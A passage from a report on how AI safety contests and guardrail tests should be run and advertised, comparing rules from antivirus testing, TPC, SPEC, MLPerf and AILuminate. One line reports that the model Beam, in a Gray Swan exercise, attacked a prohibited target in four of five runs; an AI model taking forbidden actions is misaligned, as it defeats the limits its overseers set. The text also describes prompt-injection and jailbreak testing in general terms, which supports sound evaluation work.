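Reflection co-sponsored Gray Swan's public contest on indirect prompt injection that autumn, and Beam was a contestant. The report calls the event "the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge to date". The contest was still running, so there was no final count of participants or attempts to support "largest". Its prize pool was Gray Swan's largest, but OpenAI had offered more in its 2025 Kaggle contest. "Most realistic" is easier to defend, because contestants attacked agents set up the way customers use them, but it is still an opinion about an event Reflection was helping to fund.

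The section on the contest gives no result for Beam, but it appears under the heading "Predeployment Third Party Assurance Evaluations". A hurried reader might take Beam's entry in the contest as evidence that Beam had done well.

Reflection also reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, more than any other downloadable model in its comparison. The company measured this with its own test, which it also used during development to see when changes made the model less safe. Its competitors had no chance to develop their models against this test. Although Beam leads overall, it comes second in some categories that would matter to particular buyers, as a selection of the report's 15 categories shows.

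| Type of harmful request | Beam refused or redirected | Best other model |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 96.0% | 92.2% (Nemotron 3 Ultra) |
| Violence | 88.8% | 84.8% (Muse Glimmer) |
| Self-harm | 86.9% | 88.3% (Muse Glimmer) |
| Non-sexual harm to children | 87.5% | 88.5% (Muse Glimmer) |
| Hate speech and harassment | 89.5% | 95.0% (GPT-OSS-120B) |
| Biological weapons | 83.3% | 87.4% (Muse Glimmer) |

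Beam came first in nine of the 15 categories, but not in self-harm or harm to children, which a school would probably care about most. Each category contains only 100 conversations, so gaps of one or two points could easily be chance, and the school should treat the two models as roughly equal on those subjects.

The report also places Beam on the "safety-helpfulness Pareto frontier", meaning that no other model in the comparison was better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. This is a weaker claim than it sounds, because a model that refused every request would also be on the frontier. Next to the refusal rate, Reflection AI reports that Beam answered or asked for clarification on 81.5% of harmless requests about sensitive subjects. It adds that Beam refused only 2.3% of a sample of ordinary conversations, a rate similar to its rivals'.

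The report makes a more modest claim about prompt injection: "Beam is in the low-ASR group, but not the lowest." Even this slightly overstates Beam's result. In Reflection's two tests without a protective instruction, Beam had the eighth-lowest attack success rate of 11 models (3.1%) and the sixth-lowest (3.6%). With the instruction, the second rate fell to zero in 560 attempts. Reflection warns that zero means only that it saw no successes, and that its single fixed attack did not adapt to the model. By the 3/n rule, the true rate for that attack could still be about 0.5%.

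Reflection also hired Gray Swan to attack Beam with an automated system that made up to 200 attempts in each scenario. Its report notes that a model can still be broken even if few attempts succeed. It describes Beam as having "held up strongly" on biological and chemical weapons, where the system broke fewer than half of the scenarios, and states that the system eventually broke most of them in the other areas. "Strongly" may be generous, since fewer than half could still mean nearly half, but the report gives readers enough information to disagree.

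The company also includes unflattering results. In one Gray Swan exercise that Beam could complete only by attacking something the rules prohibited, it did so in four of five runs.

### The evidence that advertising needs

In the United States, companies need evidence for factual claims in their advertising. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applied this rule to AI in a case against IntelliVision Technologies, a maker of facial recognition software.

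In December 2024 the FTC alleged that IntelliVision had advertised, without evidence, that its software was among the most accurate on the market and had "zero gender or racial bias". Quartz found a fact sheet on the company's website that put accuracy "as high as +99%", a best-case figure that doesn't indicate typical accuracy.

The FTC could compare the accuracy claim with a public ranking, because the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, tests facial recognition software from many companies. According to the complaint, quoted in Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*, IntelliVision's software was not among the 100 best in NIST's tests as of 19 December 2023. The FTC also alleged that the company had claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces but had used images of about 100,000 people, plus altered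 copies.

The choice of ranking mattered here too. NIST has one test for checking whether two photographs show the same person and another for finding a person in a large collection. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that an older IntelliVision entry ranked 74th and 95th in two categories of the second test. The company could therefore have truthfully advertised a place in NIST's top 100, but both positions are far from "one of the highest accuracy rates on the market".

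The case ended in a settlement. The final order, issued in January 2025, bars IntelliVision from misrepresenting the accuracy of its software or how its performance compares across different groups of people. The company may make claims about accuracy or lack of bias only if it has testing to support them.

An AI company that advertises a first place it actually won already has evidence for that claim. To call its model "the most secure", it also needs evidence that covers the main competitors and the kinds of attack its customers face. No contest can supply the evidence needed to call a model "unbreakable". Independent public tests are useful even to people who don't buy products based on rankings, because regulators and rivals can check companies' claims against the results. IntelliVision's claims would have been harder to challenge if NIST had never tested its software.

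Enforcement is slow, however. Biometric Update traces the gap between IntelliVision's claims and the facts to late 2018, about six years before the FTC announced its case. Contracts that restrict how entrants advertise their results can work faster, since an organiser can object as soon as an advertisement appears.

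## Rules from the testing of security products

Antivirus companies and the people who test their products argued about fairness long before the first AI safety challenge. They eventually wrote rules together and have begun to extend them to AI guardrails.

### How antivirus testing got its rules

The simplest way to test antivirus software is to scan a folder of malicious files and count how many it flags. But if some of the files are actually harmless, a product loses points for correctly ignoring them. A scan also doesn't show whether the product would stop a malicious program that is already running.

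The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) has published advice on such problems since it was founded in 2008. eWeek's *Anti-Malware Testing Guidelines Important First Step* reports that more than 40 security experts, testers and journalists took part in the discussions behind its first two documents. In one, AMTSO told testers to confirm that their samples were malicious and to be open about their methods. The other covered dynamic testing, which AMTSO's *Best Practices for Dynamic Testing* (2016) defines as exposing a computer to a live threat, for example by trying to run the malware.

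The advice did not end the disputes. Jacob (2017), in *AMTSO Membership Approves Major Step Forward in Testing Standards*, cites "several recent controversies in published tests" as the reason for developing official standards. AMTSO approved the first full version, the *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions*, in May 2018.

AMTSO has counted more than 60 members, including both testers and the vendors they test. The members elect the board from among themselves. In June 2025, AMTSO announced that people from two testing companies, AV-TEST and SecureIQLab, and two security vendors, OPSWAT and Gen, had won seats (AMTSO, 2025).

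### The Testing Protocol Standard

AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) sets out how testers and vendors should deal with each other. It covers the fairness of the process but does not guarantee accurate results, since a lab could follow every rule and still test a homework helper with attacks that no pupil would try.

#### Before the test

The tester first writes a test plan that describes the kinds of product and threat, the method, the versions and settings, and the scoring. The plan also covers where the attack samples come from and how the tester will confirm that they are malicious.

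The tester must notify every vendor whose product might be included, either directly or by posting the plan on AMTSO's website. The notice must come at least five working days and no more than two months before the test starts. A vendor can ask to be left out, but the tester may refuse, so vendors can't always avoid a bad score by declining to take part.

Each vendor decides whether to become a "participant". Participants can check how the tester has set up their product and can publish comments on their results. In return, they must disclose conflicts of interest, components from other companies, any feature that interferes with testing, and any important difference between the tested product and the one customers get. AMTSO calls a version prepared specially for a test a "golden sample".

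These disclosures would have covered the main facts in the Qihoo 360 case, the licensed engine and the unusual settings. But a participant can mark specific disclosures as confidential, in which case the tester learns about the difference but readers may not.

Vendors pay nothing to participate beyond any entry fee for the test itself, but many decline. AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026) lists two participants and six vendors that the laboratory tested without their participation. Microsoft was one of the six, although two of its employees had helped write the 2019 standard.

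#### During the test

Vendors may not change a product to influence the result, though they may continue ordinary updates. The tester must treat all products equally, whoever commissioned the test. Showing the attack samples to some vendors in advance counts as unfair.

If a test result looks badly wrong, the tester must try to contact the vendor before calling the product defective. AMTSO gives the example of a detection rate that falls from 90% to zero in a month. The rule protects vendors from careless testing. It also protects buyers, who gain nothing from the score of an incorrectly installed product.

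#### After the test

The published report must disclose how the test was funded, any important conflicts of interest, the exact product versions, and other services that vendors could have bought from the tester. Participants can attach comments, and the tester may reply once to each.

Testers may also let vendors dispute individual results. This corrects errors, but mostly those that lowered the vendor's score. Suppose a guardrail catches 80 of 100 attacks, and the lab wrongly records four catches as misses and four misses as catches. The errors cancel out, giving a score of 80. If the vendor then disputes only the four missing catches, its score rises to 84.

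Under the 2019 rules, a tester may limit disputes to clients who pay for extra consultancy, provided the tester states this in the plan. A paying vendor could then score higher than an equally good rival that had no chance to correct its results. Testers must mark any comparison in which some vendors took part in disputes and others did not. This warns readers but leaves the scores unchanged. A tester could do better by also rechecking a random sample of each product's successes.

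#### The compliance check

Finally, the tester signs a statement that it followed the rules, and AMTSO reviews the plan, the results and the comments. AMTSO aims to finish within two working days of the test's completion, so it checks the paperwork and doesn't rerun the test. The programme is active, and AMTSO (2026) listed five compliance reports issued between 5 and 16 June.

AMTSO also promises to publicly defend a compliant test if someone accuses the tester of improper behaviour, which makes it hard for AMTSO to investigate the accusation impartially.

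The standard does not fully prevent selective disclosure. A tester can withdraw a test from the compliance process at any time. If the test is never published, AMTSO removes the notice and plan from its website. Readers therefore can't tell from the site how many tests a lab started and abandoned.

### The 2026 guidelines for AI agents

AMTSO released a draft of its first guidelines on AI security, *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), in June 2026. Public review closed in July, and AMTSO adopted and published a final version on 2 September, according to its *Documents*. The details below come from the June draft.

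The draft applies to products that protect AI agents. It excludes a model's own resistance to jailbreaks, so it would be more useful for comparing guardrails such as Lakera Guard and Gray Swan's Cygnal than for ranking Claude against Gemini.

#### Separating the guardrail from the model

An attack normally counts as a valid test only if it causes harm when the guardrail is off. If the model refuses on its own, the tester records the refusal but gives the guardrail no credit.

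This rule can leave very few attacks to test with. In Unit 42's study of cloud platforms, the model itself refused all but 14 of the 123 jailbreaks, leaving too few to rank the output filters reliably. Testers have to collect more attacks when the model is more cautious. They could use a less cautious model instead, as Amazon did in its Nova challenge, but customers might run the guardrail with a model that behaves quite differently.

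The draft recommends checking the attacks both before and after the test, because a developer may update the model in between. An attack that worked on Monday might fail on Friday because of the update, and testers would wrongly credit the guardrail.

Models also respond differently to the same input from one run to the next. Suppose an attack succeeds in 30% of runs without the guardrail. One failure with the guardrail on is very weak evidence that the guardrail works, since the attack would fail 70% of the time anyway. Twenty failures in a row would be much better evidence, because a useless guardrail would produce that result in fewer than one in 1,000 sets of 20 runs. AMTSO leaves the number of runs to the tester, but asks for the spread of results instead of a single pass or fail.

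#### What counts as protection

A guardrail can earn credit at any stage of an attack. If it misses a malicious instruction hidden in an email but stops the agent from forwarding the user's files, that counts as prevention because the user is safe. If it raises an alarm only after the files have been sent, it has detected the attack without preventing it, and the tester should count that separately.

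Testers should also try legitimate tasks that look suspicious, such as an analyst exporting a large set of records to an approved address. They should report false alarms separately from the attack results, so that a high detection rate can't hide them.

#### Scenarios from vendors

Vendors may supply test scenarios, but under the draft, testers should avoid giving too much weight to any one vendor's contributions. Where feasible, they should report how many scenarios came from each source.

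The share of scenarios a vendor supplies can decide the ranking. Suppose guardrail A's maker supplies 40 of 100 scenarios. A catches 95% of those and 70% of the others, for a total of 80. Guardrail B catches 75% of all 100 and comes second. If A's maker had supplied only ten scenarios, with the same detection rates, A would have scored 72.5 and come second.

This can happen without anyone cheating, because a company naturally builds its guardrail around the attacks it knows about and would contribute those same attacks.

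These are only recommendations, and many come with qualifications such as "where feasible", but they are more specific about AI than the 2019 standard. A tester following both would publish the plan in advance and could not credit a guardrail with the model's own refusals.

### SecureIQLab's test of AI guardrails

SecureIQLab, a testing company in Austin, Texas, planned one of the first tests of AI guardrails under AMTSO's rules. Its *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (4 March 2026) says it follows version 1.3 of AMTSO's standard.

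The plan lists 18 products under consideration, including ones from Google, Palo Alto Networks, F5, HiddenLayer and Lakera, which now appears under the name of the security company Check Point. SecureIQLab's criteria for choosing vendors include market presence, recognition by industry analysts and, for newer companies, interest in being tested. The list omits Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, although many businesses will compare the listed products with the guardrails built into their cloud platform.

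#### Scenarios and scoring

Of the 32 scenarios, eight test what users send to the system, 13 test what the model produces, and three test the documents it retrieves. The other eight check for false alarms. In one, the guardrail should recognise that a 16-digit number is not a payment card number. In another, it should allow a training document that discusses prompt injection.

SecureIQLab planned to use each vendor's recommended default settings, without custom tuning, and to run every test case several times. Using the defaults makes it harder for a vendor to win with a configuration that few customers use. But the public plan lists the eight kinds of harmless request in the test, so vendors can prepare for them. The results on harmless requests may therefore make the products look better than they are, unless SecureIQLab also tries kinds it hasn't announced.

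Each attack earns a score based on two questions, whether the product blocked it and whether it kept a useful record.

| Blocked | Recorded | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 100% |
| Yes | No | 75% |
| No | Yes | 25% |
| No | No | 0% |

A product that records every attack but blocks none would score 25%, the same as one that blocks a third of attacks without recording them and misses the rest. The second product is far more useful to a school that has nobody to read the records. In a later draft, AMTSO asks testers to report prevention and detection separately, which would let the school see the difference. SecureIQLab's scoring table also has no category for attacks that the model itself refuses.

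#### Funding, withdrawal and disputes

SecureIQLab says it paid for the test itself and no vendor commissioned it. It planned to earn money afterwards by selling vendors the right to use the results in their marketing. A vendor that finished last would have little reason to buy that right, so SecureIQLab could expect to earn more if more products did well. This is a milder conflict of interest than taking payment from one vendor in advance, but readers should know about it, and the plan discloses it.

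A vendor can withdraw from a SecureIQLab test only if its product is outside the test's scope, its product is not yet generally available, or SecureIQLab decides that publishing the result would not serve the public interest. The report lists vendors that withdraw early as "Participant, not tested" and those that withdraw later as "Tested, not published".

These labels are a good idea. Vendors have until the end of the dispute period to request withdrawal, so a firm could see a bad score and then look for an acceptable reason to hide it. With the label, buyers would at least know that a result existed. On Arena, by contrast, a developer can withdraw a private version without leaving a public trace.

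Vendors get two weeks to dispute their results. If SecureIQLab accepts a dispute, it applies any change in scoring to every product. This helps when the scoring rule was wrong, but it helps less when the lab misread one product's records, because only that product's vendor is likely to notice the mistake.

#### Results

AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) gives 20 July 2026 as the publication date. SecureIQLab had apparently published no results by early December, so outsiders cannot yet judge how well the rules worked in practice.

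The plan's signature page gives the test number as TP158, but AMTSO lists the guardrail test as TP193. According to SecureIQLab's *RSA Conference 2026*, TP158 is the company's test of cloud firewalls. Someone probably copied the number from the older plan. The mistake is harmless, but it is a small warning because it appears on the page where the company vouches for the test.

### NSS Labs' guardrail programme

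NSS Labs, also in Austin, started a similar programme in March 2026. Its lead partner is Keysight, which makes network testing equipment and isn't on SecureIQLab's list of guardrail vendors.

The programme's background material had more vendor involvement. NSS Labs (2026) wrote two white papers on AI security with help from Amazon Web Services, F5 and Microsoft, all of which sell guardrails. One suggests questions for buyers to ask when choosing a product. Knowles (2026), in *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears*, quotes a Microsoft security architect who called the guidance "vendor-agnostic".

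It may well be neutral between those three companies, but they would still find it easier than a small rival would to suggest questions that their own products answer well. They also share an interest in persuading buyers that a model needs separate protection. General-purpose Claude models beat dedicated guardrails at spotting attacks in legal contracts, which suggests that separate protection isn't always necessary.

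NSS Labs (2026) released its test method in April and accepted comments from vendors and customers until 15 May. The method covers eight areas, from prompt injection to speed, and uses hundreds of thousands of attack variations. Vendors don't see all the test cases in advance, which makes it harder to train on the test. The number of variations is less impressive, though, if many are slight rewordings of the same attack.

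NSS Labs tests each product only on the features that its vendor publicly documents, and it doesn't plan to name an overall winner. It seems fair not to fail a product for lacking a feature its vendor never claimed. But a vendor whose guardrail handles AI agents badly could avoid a poor result by leaving agents out of its documentation. Buyers will need to check which features weren't tested as well as the scores.

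#### What a retest can show

Vendors can respond to a bad result by fixing their products, as NSS Labs' earlier work on firewalls shows. In November 2025, NSS Labs published tests of seven firewalls, whose security scores ranged from 46.37% to 99.59%. It rated products from Palo Alto Networks and Fortinet "Caution" because some disguised attacks could get past them. Both companies released fixes, and NSS Labs raised the products' ratings to "Recommended" 20 days after the first results.

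Customers who installed the updates clearly gained from this. But unless the lab also tried new disguises of the same kind, the new ratings are weak evidence of protection against other attacks.

Even a good retest soon goes out of date. In *The times, they are a-changing*, Liles (2026) proposes continuous independent testing because attackers are exploiting new weaknesses faster. Liles writes for Cisco's research group, and Cisco sells firewalls, but the argument applies equally to its competitors.

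### Vendors as authors of the rules

Vendors help write the rules that AMTSO's testers follow. Of the 15 named members of the working group for the 2019 standard, ten worked for security vendors and two for the testing laboratories AV-Comparatives and SE Labs. The 2026 draft was more balanced, with testing companies supplying about half of the contributors.

Surf Wiki, which copies articles from Wikipedia, reports that some testers have objected to the number of vendors in AMTSO. A few left, and some of those later rejoined.

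NSS Labs, an earlier testing company, took its objections to court. CrowdStrike had already sued it in 2017 to stop it from publishing a test of CrowdStrike's product, but the court refused to block publication. The two companies settled in 2019, and NSS Labs withdrew the results, admitting that its testing was incomplete and that it had not configured the product properly.

In 2018 NSS Labs sued AMTSO, CrowdStrike, ESET and Symantec under antitrust law, which forbids competitors from acting together to restrict competition. The concern was that vendors could use a shared standard to shut out testers they disliked. Surf Wiki reports that the case was later dismissed and that NSS Labs closed soon afterwards. Today's NSS Labs is a new company with the same chief executive, Vikram Phatak.

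The withdrawn CrowdStrike results are a good argument for letting vendors check a tester's settings, since even an experienced lab can get them wrong. But a tester that depends on vendors for access, fees and a compliance certificate may hesitate to publish results those vendors dislike. The dismissal of the lawsuit did not settle whether the rules balance these two concerns well.

Some of the rules go against vendors' interests. Testers can include a product without its maker's consent, and participants must disclose golden samples. Other rules suit vendors better, especially the one that allows access to the dispute process to be sold.

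The conflicts of interest inside AMTSO involve testers too. David Ellis of SecureIQLab signed the guardrail test plan and was re-elected in 2025 to the board of AMTSO, which checks compliance. According to AMTSO, its president, Stefan Dumitrascu, is the founder and chief executive of Artifact Security, which also runs tests. If Artifact Security asks for a compliance check, AMTSO will have to judge the work of its president's firm.

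Nobody on the 2019 working group represented the people who buy security software. AMTSO could make its rules more credible by giving schools, hospitals and other customers a real share of the votes. These customers would have little reason to protect a weak product or a careless tester, though it might be hard to find some with enough time and expertise.

### Which rules suit an open contest

Many of these rules would work in a public AI safety challenge with little change. The difficulties come mainly from the crowd of attackers, who choose their own methods and learn as they go.

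| Rule for security tests | Use in an open contest |
|---|---|
| Publish the plan in advance | Yes, but organisers should keep the exact scenarios secret |
| Disclose funding, conflicts and other services | Yes |
| Declare special versions of a product | Yes |
| Name products that withdraw | Yes, if entrants agree to this when they sign up |
| Report who supplied the scenarios | Yes |
| Let vendors check their settings | Yes, but before the contest starts |
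| Confirm that attacks work without the guardrail | Partly, by replaying recorded attempts |
| Give every product the same attacks | Only in a later replay |
| Repeat the test | Not with the same crowd in the same state of knowledge |

#### Settings and replays

A laboratory can correct a wrong setting and run the test again, but a contest organiser can't start over with the same 464 people, because they would remember what they had learned. Vendors should therefore approve their settings before the contest, preferably after a short trial, and should have no right to complain about them later.

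To find out whether a guardrail or the model stopped an attack, organisers can replay the recorded messages with the guardrail off. This works well for a single email or document but is only approximate for a long conversation, because different replies would have led the attacker to write different messages.

A replay can also give every product the same attacks, as Gray Swan did with its 2,679 successful ones. But that turns the contest into a static test, and the attacks may work better against the models they were written for. Advance access is also a problem, because partner laboratories had already received the attacks on their own models. Under AMTSO's rules, a tester that knows about such earlier exposure should disclose it next to the scores.

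#### Equal treatment without identical attacks

Contest organisers can give each product a similar chance of facing skilled attackers, even though they can't make the attacks identical. Gray Swan's random false names helped with this. Organisers could go further by assigning contestants to models at random and giving each model the same number of attempts, though contestants might find that less fun.

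They can also estimate how much the ranking depends on who happened to take part. One way is to divide the contestants at random into two groups and rank the models separately for each. If two models change places between the rankings, their order is not reliable. The groups must not share attacks during the contest, which is another reason for rules like Gray Swan's ban on publishing attacks early.

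#### Two-sided disputes

In a laboratory test, only the vendors have much reason to challenge individual results, so corrections tend to raise the scores. Contests have an advantage here because attackers also have a reason to challenge results. In Gray Swan's 2025 contest, attackers could appeal when a judge wrongly rejected a break. On their own, these appeals bias the scores downward, because no attacker will appeal against a break that the judge wrongly accepted.

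An organiser could let vendors and attackers appeal to the same independent experts, with the product's name hidden. Vendors would look for breaks that were wrongly counted, and attackers for any that were missed. Vendors have larger staffs, so the organiser might need to limit appeals on each side.

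## Rules from computing and machine-learning benchmarks

Computer makers had to deal with self-serving test results in the 1980s. Sellers of database systems advertised how many transactions, such as bank withdrawals, their machines could process per second. Each ran its own version of the test and could leave out whatever slowed its product down. In 1988 eight companies founded the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) to agree on a common version. Workstation makers founded what became the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) the same year.

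AMTSO's rules mainly govern outside laboratories. In computing benchmarks, vendors usually run the tests themselves, so the rules focus on what a vendor may do to its own product and how its rivals can check.

### The TPC

#### Benchmark specials

A company can win a test by adding a feature that is useful only in the test. In 1993 the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused the database company Oracle of doing this with an option that sped up the short, simple transactions in a TPC test. Standish said that a typical customer wouldn't use the option. Oracle replied, fairly, that it had followed the rules, since the TPC had none on the subject. The TPC then banned what it called "benchmark specials", and Oracle withdrew its results.

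The ban covers any product, technology or price whose main purpose is to improve TPC results without a matching benefit in real use. A company's purpose is hard to prove, so the TPC lists signs to look for:

- whether the feature is generally available, documented and supported
- whether restrictions make it useless outside the benchmark
- whether it exploits the limited nature of the test
- whether the vendor discourages customers from using it
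- whether it demands unusual skill from the customer
- whether any customers actually use it.

No single sign is decisive. The TPC asks which way most of the evidence points and does not require certainty.

Suppose the maker of a homework helper enters a contest with a version that sends every message to a second, expensive model for checking. That version is almost certainly a benchmark special if the firm neither sells it nor mentions it in its documentation. But if schools can buy it at a published price and several have done so, it isn't one, even if the firm built it a month before the contest.

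The drawback is that somebody has to weigh the evidence in each case, and vendors keep finding gaps. The TPC reports a system's price along with its speed, so that a vendor can't win just by building an enormous machine. According to IT Jungle (2004), vendors in the early 1990s could simulate users with software but had to include the price of the terminals that real users would need, so they soon created special low-cost terminals. If an AI challenge ranked guardrails by cost as well as protection, vendors would probably offer special discounts to improve their rankings.

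#### Auditors

The TPC requires an independent auditor to check a result on its main benchmarks before the vendor publishes it. The specification for TPC-D, an early benchmark, contains a checklist for the auditor and requires a "full disclosure report" on the test. Other members then have 60 days to challenge the result.

Strict, audited rules help readers who can't inspect a vendor's system themselves. However, the blog post *Ignoring Rules When Benchmarking Databases* (2021) describes following every TPC rule as expensive and time-consuming, and explains which ones people usually skip in informal tests. Strict rules can therefore push vendors towards unofficial tests, which nobody audits.

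The vendor also pays the auditor, who may lose the client's next job by rejecting a result. An auditor who approves a bad result risks losing the TPC's certification, but that risk is serious only if someone is likely to notice. The auditors are therefore probably credible partly because rivals read the reports afterwards. An AI safety challenge that hired an auditor but published too little for rivals to check would benefit much less from the audit.

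*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that governments require AI companies to pay for outside evaluations but not let them pick the evaluator. A contest organiser could similarly charge every entrant a fee and draw the auditor by lot.

#### Unofficial results

The TPC also restricts how companies use its tests outside the official process. Its fair-use guide requires them to disclose every deviation from the specification near the start of a publication and prohibits comparing official results with results from other workloads.

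In 2020, the chip maker Nvidia announced that its DGX A100 systems had "shattered" a TPC test of big-data analysis and had run the smaller version 37 times as fast as the previous record holder. According to BigDATAwire's *TPC Accuses Nvidia of Violating Rules in Benchmark Test* (2021), the TPC accused Nvidia of altering the test and not submitting official results. Nvidia denied wrongdoing and said it was working with the TPC to submit official results.

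The systems may well have been much faster. But the accusation came about seven months after the announcement, when Nvidia had already received most of the publicity.

### SPEC and the Intel compiler

SPEC's best-known test measures how fast a computer runs a set of real programs. The result depends partly on the compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the processor. A better compiler can speed up many programs, and SPEC wants to reward that, so its rule 1.4 requires that any optimisation help a wider class of programs than the ones in the test.

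In 2024 SPEC found that Intel's compiler had broken this rule. One program in the SPEC CPU 2017 test converts documents between formats. According to the ruling, which ServeTheHome reproduces, the compiler used advance knowledge of this program's code and data to make a change of "narrow applicability".

SPEC attached a note to more than 2,600 published results and stopped publishing new ones that used the optimisation. It kept the existing results in its database for historical reference, although Tom's Hardware described them as invalidated. This is a sensible way to handle a problem discovered late, because it keeps the mistake on record without misleading buyers.

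The note gives SPEC's conclusion but not the analysis behind it or the size of the advantage. The overall integer score is the geometric mean of ten programs' results, the tenth root of their product. If the optimisation made one program 50% faster, the overall score would rise by about 4% (1.5^(1/10) ≈ 1.04). Because SPEC publishes the result for each program, readers can recalculate the score from the other nine. Publishing results for each scenario in an AI contest would allow the same kind of check.

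Unlike in Qihoo 360's case, customers could use the same compiler as the testers, but they couldn't expect the same gain on their own programs. Similarly, training a guardrail on last year's attacks would help little against new ones.

The note also affected companies that had not written the compiler. In ServeTheHome's example, it now appears on the result for a Dell server, though Dell may not have known what the compiler was doing. Many firms sell AI products built on another company's model and could inherit a problem in the same way.

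SPEC was slow to catch the optimisation, which seems to have been in the compiler since 2022. Companies also have more time to tune their products to a test as it gets older. SPEC retired the 2017 test on 17 November 2026 and replaced it with SPEC CPU 2026. Replacing a test makes narrow optimisations for the old one worthless, but buyers can no longer compare new products directly with old ones.

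### MLPerf

MLCommons, a nonprofit association of technology companies and universities, runs the MLPerf tests, which measure how quickly computer systems train and run AI models, not whether the models are safe. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) reports a record 27 submitters in one round.

#### Review by competitors

MLPerf submitters inspect one another's code and results before publication, and a committee rules on objections. Rivals make good inspectors because they know which tricks to look for, want to find them, and don't have to be paid. AMD's *Posts tagged MLPerf* presents this review as validation of the company's results. For the September 2026 round, AMD also published software and instructions for repeating its tests.

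The weakness is that the reviewers are all vendors and mostly work in private. MLCommons publishes the rules, but they allow only committee members and that round's submitters to see the discussions, votes and specific decisions. A decision sets no precedent, though the committee is supposed to write any general lesson into the rules. Some secrecy is reasonable because submissions can reveal unreleased products, but it prevents customers from telling whether the committee treats a small company as leniently as a large one.

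Suppose ten vendors all use a trick that makes their systems look 20% faster than they are in ordinary use. Any of them could report the others, but it would then have to stop using the trick too. If they all keep quiet, the ranking is about the same as it would be without the trick, and all ten products look better to buyers. Competitors are therefore good at exposing a trick that only some of them use but bad at exposing one that benefits them all, even without any agreement between them.

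A narrow definition of a jailbreak would benefit every model developer, so an AI safety review panel should include attackers and customers as well as developers.

MLCommons lets the public read some of the debate over its rules. In the online discussion *Address issue #122 according to Inf WG discussion*, Sequeira proposed a definition of reproducible software to prevent companies from filling a category for research systems with results that nobody could repeat. Another participant wanted the software to be publicly downloadable. Public access to these arguments helps because such details can determine which companies are able to enter.

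#### Audits

MLPerf also audits some submissions. *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, 2022) allows an auditor to examine anything suspicious, even if it isn't on the official list, and requires the auditor to record the submitter's answers in the audit report. This discretion makes the audit harder for submitters to prepare for, but it also means that two auditors may treat similar submissions differently.

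Random audits of only a few entrants rarely catch cheating. If an organiser audits one of 27 entrants at random in each round, a company that cheats every time has a 69% chance of getting through ten rounds without an audit. The organiser would have to impose heavy penalties or choose some of the entrants to audit based on rivals' suspicions.

#### Products that are not yet on sale

MLPerf sorts systems into three categories: those that customers can already buy or rent, "preview" systems that must become available soon afterwards, and research or internal systems. HPCwire (2022) reports that Nvidia entered its new H100 chip as a preview, promising to make it available within six months, and that the H100 ran up to 4.5 times as fast as systems using the older A100.

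A company that enters a preview must later submit the finished product and show that it performs at least as well. Otherwise MLCommons marks the earlier result as invalid. The same rule would suit an AI challenge in which a firm enters a guardrail it plans to release the next month. The rule lets buyers learn about new products early and gives firms a reason not to enter something they can't deliver.

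After a live contest, the retest would have to replay recorded attacks, preferably with some new ones added. The firm would still have had months of publicity before anyone discovered that the finished version was worse.

#### Advertising

MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* bar companies from comparing an MLPerf result with one that did not follow the MLPerf rules. When a company compares two MLPerf results, it must mention any difference in test version, category, number of chips or verification by MLCommons. It must also explain differences between the "closed" division, where the rules restrict changes to the AI model, and the "open" division, where companies have more freedom.

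Under similar rules, the maker of DKnownAI Guard could still advertise its two first places, but would have to label them unverified.

The rules make advertisements longer and clumsier. They also depend on companies wanting to use the MLPerf name. If a firm calls its chip "the fastest in the world" without mentioning MLPerf, the rules don't apply, though the FTC still has authority over the claim.

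### AILuminate

MLCommons extended its benchmarking to safety in December 2024 with AILuminate, which measures how often a chatbot gives harmful answers. Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Intel and Qualcomm all had technical staff in the working group that developed it, alongside academics from Columbia, Stanford and TU Eindhoven and people from civil society (insideHPC, *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark*, 2024). Several of these companies make models that the benchmark can test, and fees from member companies help fund MLCommons.

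The benchmark has 12,000 practice prompts for developers and about as many hidden prompts for the official test. A company whose staff helped write the list of hazards knows what the test covers and probably understands the grading better than an outsider, even if it never sees a hidden prompt. The practice set reduces this advantage by giving every developer thousands of examples.

#### What a grade means

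The official test has five grades, from Poor to Excellent. Excellent requires an almost perfect record, and the other four grades depend on how a system compares with a reference system. "Very Good" therefore means that a chatbot gave fewer harmful answers than the reference system.

MLCommons publishes a separate grade for each hazard, and these are more useful to a school than the overall grade. An advertising rule should require vendors to link to the hazard grades and explain that the scale is relative.

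#### The jailbreak benchmark

A related benchmark adds jailbreaks to the prompts and measures how much worse the model then does, a difference MLCommons calls the "resilience gap". According to MLCommons, none of the 39 models tested did as well with the jailbreaks as without them. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports that no system earned Excellent and three earned Very Good in the text-only part.

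This MLCommons benchmark is a draft. MLCommons acknowledges that it covers only English and single-message attacks, and that the software grading the answers makes too many errors for high-stakes decisions. MLCommons keeps the attacks secret and has removed the companies' names from the results.

The anonymity stops a firm from advertising a score that MLCommons considers immature, and it may have made companies more willing to take part. But although customers learn that every model has a problem, they can't tell which model has the smallest one.

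MLCommons planned to release version 1.0 of the benchmark in the first quarter of 2026. It had apparently not done so by early December, and the benchmark's main page still lists version 0.5 as a draft. Anonymity is reasonable during a short trial, but it mostly protects the makers of weak products if the trial continues indefinitely.

### The ARC Prize

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, tests whether AI systems can solve unfamiliar puzzles. It doesn't test safety, but it has an unusually complete policy on hidden tests.

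#### Three levels of secrecy

The foundation's latest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* lists 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" and 55 private. Anyone can practise on the public games, so the foundation doesn't treat public scores as a valid measure of progress.

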